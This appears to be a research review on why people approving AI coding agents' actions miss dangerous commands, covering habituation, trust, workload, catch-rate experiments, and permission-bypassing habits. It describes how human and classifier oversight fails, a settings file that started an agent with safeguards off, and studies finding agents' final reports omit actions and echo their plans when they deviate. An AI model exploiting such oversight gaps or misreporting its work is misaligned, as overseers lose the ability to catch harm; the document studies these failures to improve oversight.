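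In one study, people who had seen routine notices paid less attention to a later security message and were less likely to choose the safe option. The effect was stronger when the message looked more like the notices. Tired people should respond less to anything, so the researchers tested for fatigue by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security message. They concluded that fatigue wasn't the cause. A few minutes of harmless prompts may therefore be enough to habituate a reviewer to a dangerous request before they have seen one.

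It is less certain how far this applies to people who answer prompts for a living. In Ancker and colleagues' study, clinicians' responses to new reminders did not steadily decline, although clinicians accepted fewer reminders when many were repeats.

### An agent that is usually right

Reviewers may also check less because they trust the agent. Researchers use the term "complacency" for insufficient checking of a usually reliable system. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures well in either case.

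Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people automated diagnoses of faults in a simulated control system, and compared the readings each person looked up with those needed to verify the diagnosis. People generally looked up too few. Those who had seen the system fail in training checked more than those who had only heard that it might. The people who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. But most of Reichenbach and colleagues' students checked carefully after being warned to, so low checking isn't inevitable.

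Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents create these conditions. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and the agent usually does well enough that they have little reason to step in. The paper cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

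The paper also argues that long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. If so, *d′* would fall even for reviewers who want to check carefully. However, this is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from chatbots and older kinds of automation, so the effect is plausible but hardly established for people reviewing agents.

### Finding the cause of a lower catch rate

If a reviewer's catch rate falls during a session with an agent, rarity, habituation, trust and workload could each be responsible. They predict different responses to changes in the task:

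| Cause | Likely effect on *d′* | What should raise the catch rate again |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold because harm is rare | Little or none | More frequent harm, or a higher personal cost for misses |
| Habituation to the prompt | Falls | A break or a new appearance, with the same facts and workload |
| Trust in the agent | Falls if the reviewer verifies less | Seeing the agent fail, or having no competing task |
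| Shortcut because of workload | Falls, mainly when the harm is in a skipped fact | Fewer requests, more time, or facts that take less effort to find |

I inferred these predictions from separate lines of research, and no experiment here tested all four causes together. The causes will also overlap in practice. A developer who trusts an agent may take the shortcut of reading only its plan, and a lighter workload wouldn't necessarily change that. A break relieves both habituation and workload. Changing one thing at a time would be more informative, for instance redesigning the prompt while keeping the number of requests the same.

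### When checking less makes sense

Some of the decline in checking may be reasonable. Evans and colleagues call the response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most natural settings, because it usually makes sense to be cautious about reporting something very unlikely. They doubt that this holds for cancer screening, where missing a case is so serious.

We can estimate when a reviewer has seen enough harmless requests to stop checking. Suppose they start with no idea how often some kind of request is harmful, so that every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After *n* harmless requests in a row, the chance that the next one is harmful is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which is 1 in 102 after a hundred requests. A full review of the six facts takes 42 seconds. If it always reveals the harm, it is worth doing as long as

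chance of harm × time lost through a miss > 42 seconds

If missing a harmful request would mean losing half an hour of work, reviewing stops being worthwhile once the chance that a request is harmful falls below 1 in 43, after about 41 harmless requests. If it would mean losing 100 hours, the chance has to fall below about 1 in 8,600, which would take nearly three months at a hundred requests a day. A developer could therefore reasonably stop checking easily restored deletions within a day but keep checking permanent ones for months.

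This reasoning works only if the reviewer knows that the earlier requests were harmless, which they can't if nobody reports the harm, and if the next request is of the same kind. A thousand safe deletions on a test machine provide little evidence about uploads from a live server, so the reviewer should restart the count when the action, the data or the destination changes. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) points out that people can also make search errors when they expect targets to be more or less common than they are.

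We can distinguish justified learning from a lapse by which changes a reviewer responds to. A reviewer who has learned from experience should start checking again when a relevant fact changes, but not when the prompt changes color. A habituated reviewer might respond to the new color but miss the changed fact.

But even a sensible reviewer can respond only to changes they can see. After the agent rewrote `./backup.sh` in the earlier example, the morning's approvals were almost useless as evidence that the script was safe. The developer wouldn't have known to repeat the full review without checking whether the script had changed.

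## How often people catch harmful agent actions

The most direct evidence on how often reviewers catch harmful actions comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

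Testers denied the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers denied six that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

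| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one in ten commands (110) got past both the testers and the classifier. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so adding their denials to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and the classifier seem to have had trouble with the same commands. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two odd ones could have produced this pattern.

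It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who denied every command would have caught every harmful one.

### What the testers had at stake

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Permanently deleting files from a throwaway machine harms nobody, so some testers may have read the command and sensibly approved it. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

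The testers' skill level is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in the caption of the accompanying chart. Someone who can't read shell commands won't recognize a dangerous one, but the company doesn't break down the catch rate by experience.

Anthropic published the result when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. It also designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, and it doesn't describe how it or the vendor chose the test commands. These facts don't make the count of 143 wrong, but an outsider might have chosen commands that suited the classifier less well.

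The comparison is also with people who answer prompts as they ordinarily would. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### The drop after 50 prompts

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognize. Of the results here, this one comes closest to measuring how the number of prompts affects people who approve an agent's actions.

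Most of the misses have little to do with that drop, though. If testers had kept up their early catch rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 misses would have remained. Whatever made people approve the dangerous command was mostly at work early in the session. (Anthropic doesn't define "early", and some habituation may already have set in by then.)

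Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group either. If the catch rate stayed between 5% and 17% throughout, at most about 300 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. About 15 of those 300 would have denied it, so the catch rate after 50 prompts may depend on a handful of people.

More seriously, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command would appear. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw it late. Suppose careful testers catch half of all dangerous commands, hasty ones catch 3%, and neither group changes during the session. If careful testers make up 30% of the people who see the command early but only 4% of those who see it late, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% without anybody becoming less attentive.

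Even if the timing was random, the figures don't show what changed in the testers. Either a threshold that rose by 0.7 standard deviations or a growing share of testers who had stopped reading would produce the same fall. Anthropic doesn't report what testers looked at or how long they took. It also didn't vary how hard the commands were to judge, so the experiment is evidence about volume but not complexity.

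### When people expect trouble

People catch far more harmful requests when they are looking for them, or at least when such requests are common. Three other tests had much higher catch rates, and in all three, harmful requests made up a far larger share of the total than a working developer is likely to see.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry judged all 18 actions in an agent's simulated day, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on a third, informal test, a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. It covers more than 40,000 runs of about ten commands each.

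| Test | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked about every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% | Not reported overall |

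The table can't isolate the effect of rarity because the tests also differed in their participants, interfaces and kinds of harm. One of the seven excessive actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. They caught the other six 68% of the time. The requests in Hossain and colleagues' test were often harmful only because of something the agent had done several steps earlier, and the catch rate rose to 76% when the prompt set out that connection.

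Players of the game missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of commands that the company considers clearly dangerous. The commands differed, and people who choose to play a security game probably know more about security than average. But the gap is so large that an inability to recognize danger probably doesn't explain most of the testers' misses. More likely, they barely read the commands or didn't think the danger mattered in a test environment. If they barely read the commands, they were closer to rubber-stamping than to using a shortcut and focusing on the wrong fact.

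Being on guard led players in the game to block safe commands too. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then more again towards the end of a run. The late rise could be early fatigue, or just players running out of time.

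People who have no particular reason to suspect an agent seldom notice anything. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants do tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Some participants got only a one-time notice about risks at the start. Of these, 8.6% said afterwards that they had noticed something unusual or might have done. Technical professionals did no better, at 6.8% against 9.6% for everyone else. (The paper gives the size of this group as 101 in one place and 183 in another.)

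This figure is in the same low range as Anthropic's 13.6%, though it isn't a catch rate, because noticing something odd isn't the same as denying a request. In both studies, people were concentrating on a task when the harm appeared without warning.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

Unlike the experiments, Anthropic's usage data come from people working on real projects, but nobody has sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous command and users catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did. Users approve 97% of prompts, so they reject 30 of every 1,000, and only about one rejection in 220 would stop a dangerous command. Users would make the rest for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to do the job differently. The rejection rate could therefore double or halve with almost no effect on safety.

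That makes the trend hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an approval rate of roughly 93%, based on the company's telemetry. If the two figures count the same thing, rejections have fallen by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have improved, and the people who still answer prompts may be a different group now that auto mode is available. The post asserts that people pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them, but gives no data. The later drop from 17% to 5% comes closest to supporting the claim.

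### Why people reject more plans

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That may well be right, because plans are written in ordinary language and appear much less often than permission prompts. But at least three other explanations would also account for the gap.

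Rejecting a plan can be a mild response, since a user who likes most of it can ask the agent to change the rest. Denying a command is a blunter way to ask for a change.

A plan also gives people more to disagree with. If it contains 16 decisions, and users object to each one 3% of the time, the chance that they object to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. This matches the reported rate without any extra scrutiny per decision. Real plans vary in length, and objections to different parts of a plan aren't independent. Still, the gap alone isn't evidence of closer reading.

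People who ask an agent for a plan before it edits anything may also be more cautious, or have harder tasks, than those who don't. To compare attention fairly, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to review either plans or permission prompts, and plant the same harmful step in some of each.

### Permissions that remove the prompt

The approval rate also excludes actions that users have allowed in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run arbitrary code. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users, which would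 mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about a quarter of all users have a very broad rule.

Users began 25% of interactive sessions with permissions bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A rule that allows every Python command is a noncompensatory shortcut, because it approves a command based on its first word, whatever the script does. Unlike a shortcut that a tired reviewer uses at the prompt, the rule is set once, perhaps when the user is fresh and thinking about a harmless script, and then applies to every later script, including ones that don't exist yet.

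Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of Codex users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off. Trębacz and colleagues also list reviewer fatigue among the reasons people approve commands they don't fully understand, but they don't measure how often people catch harmful commands.

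Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that didn't make the command's effect clear. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out the times it caused no damage.

People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

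That may be true of many users, but it's weak evidence that they catch harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). One would also expect more interruptions when users have fewer prompts at which to object. An interruption comes after the agent has started, which is soon enough to correct a bad edit but often too late to prevent a deletion or an upload. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since users who disliked the agent's early work had less reason to stay.

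### Code reviewers over seven months

To find out whether people change, it helps to follow the same ones over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, did this with 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents on public GitHub projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared early ones with late ones:

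| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The third row is the remainder after the other two outcomes. Reviewers became more willing to approve, and their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Splitting each person's reviews in half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because it compares averages instead of the two extremes. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

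Of the 14.5-percentage-point rise in approvals, 8.9 points came from fewer reviews that left comments but no decision, and only 5.6 came from fewer requests for changes. A reviewer who once wrote "looks fine, one question" and now simply approves would add to the 8.9 points without letting through anything they would earlier have blocked.

By contrast, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes both the time the request sat in a queue and the time the reviewer spent on it, so a growing backlog would explain the increase even if nobody read more slowly.

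Yu and colleagues also looked at reviews of human-written code in the same projects, with 728 reviewers appearing in both sets. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But this comparison is between groups, because only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare how the same person treated both kinds of code over time.

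### Trust, backlog or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents' code deserves more trust. They may be working through a growing backlog and end up approving requests. Or they may have become habituated and reflexively inspect less. Yu and colleagues favor habituation, mainly because approvals rose while comments fell. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

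That argument depends on comments showing how closely reviewers inspect code, which they do only partly. Reviewers mostly comment on lines they want to question or change, so better code gets fewer comments even from someone who reads all of it. The researchers also found that the people whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most, but better code would have the same effect.

The increase in approvals could by itself account for much of the drop in comments. If approvals never came with inline comments and the average for all other reviews stayed the same, the increase would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is nearly the whole decline to 0.79. Some approvals surely do come with comments, so the real effect must be smaller, but the data don't show how much smaller.

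Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved, which they acknowledge is a crucial gap. The agents all received updates during 2025. To separate the effect of these updates from a change in the reviewers, they estimated whether each person's approval rose with the number of reviews they had done or with the date. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers and the date for 46%, and they conclude that experience matters more. This is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But each person's review count also rises over time, so with a median of 17 reviews per person, the two effects are very hard to separate.

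Even if experience does lead reviewers to approve more, that doesn't necessarily mean they take less care. The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for code written by people. A developer who learns to write clearer instructions will get better code and approve more of it, and this improvement depends on their own experience rather than the date.

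The comparison with human-written code also doesn't show why reviewers approved more of the agents' pull requests, because better agents, justified trust and habituation would each raise approvals for agents alone. The pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the increase.

A backlog is the explanation with the least direct support. Longer waits are consistent with it, but there was no clear relationship between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it. The study therefore provides fairly strong evidence that reviewers' behavior changed, but much weaker evidence of why. It also doesn't provide a catch rate, because nobody checked which approved changes were harmful.

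By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agent code became more common. In their sample of GitHub projects, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written code. They note that this conflicts with Yu and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible. The periods barely overlap, and Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed the code, while Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers behaved once they did. More agent code could be getting reviewed while each review becomes less thorough.

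In the reported results, agents' code gets independent review more often than human-written code does if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author checking their own work.

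## What reviewers of agents look at and what they skip

Few researchers have recorded what people supervising agents examine before they answer, so much of the evidence comes from asking them.

### What people say they check

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners described how they handle permission requests:

| What they said they do | Share | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|
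| Read requests carefully | 47.7% | Possibly weighing |
| Skim them | 33.6% | Unclear |
| Check the file the request names | 31.8% | Single cue |
| Check the command or title | 25.2% | Single cue |
| Approve by default | 20.6% | No check |

The last column, which I added, classifies habits rather than people. Respondents could choose several answers, and 107 people made about 170 choices among these five. The same person might read deletion requests carefully and approve file reads by default.

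Only careful reading might be compensatory review, and even that is uncertain, because a person can read a whole request and still decide on one fact. Some interviewees approved by default but kept certain commands, credentials or code off limits, which amounts to a lenient default with a few vetoes.

Many practitioners also have the vetoes described earlier, but most don't veto deletion. While 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, only 23.4% said they never would. The others seem to treat deletion as a reason to refuse, but not a decisive one. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something, and relies on backups in case of a mistake. Similarly, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. The same person may therefore veto administrator commands, think through deletions and only glance at the file name when the agent asks to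 make an edit.

### What makes them look harder, or less hard

Reviewers look more closely at risky or unexpected requests. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This behavior is close to the two-phase policy described earlier.

The policy works only if reviewers pick out the right requests at first look. In our backup example, `rm -rf` would probably make the developer look harder, but they might check only the directory and never open the script. If the agent had asked to run only `./backup.sh`, neither trigger would apply, because the command shows no sign of writing or deleting and the developer has seen it all morning.

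People check permission requests less carefully as they become familiar with them. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding the requests much alike, and also said there were too many to go through. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

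Three interviewees also pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment that limits the damage it can do. That can be sensible because the stakes are lower, whereas paying less attention because of a deadline is different, since the deadline doesn't make the command any safer.

These answers are the closest the survey comes to evidence about load. But the results don't compare people who get many requests with people who get few, so we can't tell whether those who get many skip more.

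### Plans and summaries as stand-ins

Some reviewers judge an agent's work by what the agent wrote about it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 17 developers, who said they rarely watched an agent while it ran. When they did, they mostly glanced at the log or noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suggest that developers gave agents small tasks, which left little to watch.

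The developers described doing most of their checking after the agent had finished. Several then relied on the agent's plan, as mentioned earlier, which meant checking the work against a single cue from before it began. How closely people checked also depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

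An agent's final summary is also an incomplete substitute for reviewing its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. They were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction than in the others.

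That figure probably overstates what readers miss. Many actions, such as opening a file, don't need a mention. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the tests" would count as reporting only one edit even if the agent had made ten.

More worryingly, the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. So a developer who compares the report with the plan may find that they agree reasonably well even when the agent did something else.

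### Prompts that leave out the effect

Reviewers sometimes miss a fact because the prompt leaves it out. Like the `python3 setup.py` prompt earlier, two more examples in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show a command but not its effect on files. In one, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. The prompt shows a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches the result. The user has to work out from the code that it changes only one word. The prompt also offers to stop asking about that editing command.

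A short command can hide harmful actions from a reviewer. Developers routinely run `cargo build` to compile a Rust program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the same command can run a script that reads the user's private login key and alters their shell settings. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents would never grant access to sensitive data, but a request to approve `cargo build` would give them no reason to refuse.

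A reviewer who judges a command by its name may not have chosen to ignore the other facts. The approval prompt gives only that cue, and the reviewer would have to open other files to learn more.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some idea of how much the missing information matters. Each prompt went to a different group:

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Comprehension score | Median time |
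|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57% | 16 s |
| Description and exact details of the call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 68% | 23 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 77% | 39 s |

People who got more information understood the requests better and approved fewer harmful ones. They also denied more harmless ones, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter threshold. By my calculation from the group averages, *d′*, which measures how well people distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.6 with the log. The short-description group caught 45% of harmful requests, and the log group caught 67.5%. If the short-description group had denied harmless requests as often as the log group did, it would have caught about 54% of harmful ones. On this rough estimate, a stricter threshold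 explains about 9 of the 22.5 percentage points of improvement, and better information explains the rest.

Even with the full log, people approved almost a third of harmful requests. They approved 25% when the harm was evident from the proposed call and 36% when it depended on earlier steps, so they evidently didn't always connect the facts on the screen.

### Programmers who checked, but not for the defect

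The most detailed record of how reviewers behave comes from reviews of finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers recorded everything the programmers did on screen and tracked their gaze with smart glasses.

Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the supplied checks and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning an error the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned people that the checks covered only basic functionality.

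People fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Outcome of the review | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Did more checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
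| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent to "check" its code, or even trying a sensible test such as a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

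In 29 of the 43 failures, people never tested a specific risk. In 23 of those 29, they had done some extra checking, so they could have looked diligent if judged by the number of tests they ran and messages they sent. The five who had the evidence but missed it resemble the students in the spacecraft experiment who opened every reading without taking it in.

These programmers could run the code as often as they liked, but someone approving a command usually can't run it first. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often people miss what an unfamiliar script does.

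### Why time was a better marker than gaze

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent fixing the defect. But when people dealt with the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), as we would expect if they were reading and thinking.

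The gaze results were inconsistent. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people made fewer fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one spot) when they fixed the defect than when they didn't, at 147 a minute compared with 167. But the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded.

Differences between people can produce this kind of reversal. Suppose one programmer makes about 130 fixations a minute and finds most defects, while another makes about 180 and finds few. Pooling their results would link fewer fixations to success, even if each programmer fixated slightly more often when they found a defect.

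The gaze measures also covered how often and how far people's eyes moved, but not which requirement or line of code they were reading. That makes them closer to a count of opened boxes than a record of which ones were opened. Gaze could still be informative if researchers linked it to particular facts.

Confidence was also a poor marker of success. After 79% of the misses, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. The 16 people with one success and one miss rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the success. People who generally rated themselves higher didn't check more than others.

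The 47.7% of survey respondents who say they read requests carefully each have their own idea of "carefully", so they may not read more than anybody else. Answers about change, such as being less careful than before, are probably more trustworthy because people are comparing themselves with how they used to be. Even so, the programmers were rating a task they had just finished, which is easier than summing up months of habit, as the survey respondents had to do.

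### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that when a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure by the agent, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more alert, but only briefly.

The second figure comes from six people. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = .046) and remained after the researchers accounted for task difficulty. But differences in skill could easily affect the result in a group this small, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because its overall rate of 40% for silent defects that came after a visible failure implies 14 successes out of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. If the extra success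 belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%.

The size of the drop is also odd. People who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects. If the failure had temporarily made people more alert, the rate should have returned to about 39% afterward. A correct result after a failure may make people less careful than they were at the start, but six people are too few to establish that.

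### Watching the agent instead of the page

Supervising an agent can also narrow what people look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people did eight online tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing eight others. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

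People supervising the agent tended to follow it. Four said they looked only at the item it selected, and two inspected only the browser tab it opened. One said they hadn't seen the other products. The display showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and often missed actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

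People said they noticed no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. With about 176 answers in each condition, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for narrowed attention comes mostly from interviews.

Yet people avoided more of the manipulation when supervising. Average avoidance rose from 72% to 85%, with increases for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, no change for four and decreases for two. Supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and they lost nothing by doing so. Operator had also done well in an earlier test without a supervisor, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. A good result therefore doesn't show that the supervisor examined the page.

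### Does load cause the selective review?

All of this is good evidence that reviewers are selective, but it doesn't show that load made them switch from weighing the facts to using a shortcut, because nobody varied the number of requests while recording which facts people examined. In the survey and interviews, people did explain their own behavior. They plausibly know when a deadline has made them skip something, but they are less likely to know which facts they would have weighed without the deadline.

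More work didn't always lead to worse review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in their first three tasks and 51% in their last three. They did extra checks about as often in both halves, but the later checks were better targeted. However, before starting the last three tasks, the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done, and reviewers rarely get that kind of feedback.

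In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. They may have been hurrying, but their answers still depended on what the agent asked to do. They approved nearly all the actions the task required, but only 35% of requests to read private messages and 21% of requests to post publicly about a trip.

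Another group in that study got only 10 prompts because a model handled the other actions. They approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% for the group with 18 prompts. Fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably stricter. But a drop from 18 to 10 is a weak test of whether volume matters, and the group with 10 prompts may have assumed the model had already removed the problems.

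Hossain and colleagues varied how many steps came before a request. When shown the full log, people approved 20 of 60 harmful requests in 12-step workflows and 19 of 60 in shorter ones. The added complexity of a longer history made almost no difference to the number of misses, at least in this small group.

People may therefore be selective from the first request because of what the prompt contains and what they think is worth checking. That would fit Anthropic's experiment, where testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. A heavier load could still make reviews worse. The programmers had six tasks, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers answered 12 requests, and the simulated day had 18 actions, but some users of coding agents face hundreds of prompts in a session.

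## Fewer requests, or requests that are easier to check

A designer can send a reviewer fewer requests, make each request easier to judge, or make a quick approval less rewarding. Most remedies that companies and researchers have tried reduce either the number or the complexity of requests, and some reduce one by increasing the other.

### When more review lets more harm through

Sending every action to a person seems like the safest policy, but it may not be if reviewing wears the person out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard, meaning an automated filter that gives each action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

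r = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of requests the reviewer has answered so far, and C is the number they can answer before they start to tire. The slope is how much reliability falls with each request after C, and r_min is the lowest it can go. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer catches all harmful requests up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

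Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labeled actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, the best share for a reviewer with this capacity, 42% got through. In the model, after the reviewer's first 25 requests, each harmless one lowers the catch rate for later requests by two percentage points, down to a minimum, so holding back harmless requests helps the reviewer catch dangerous ones.

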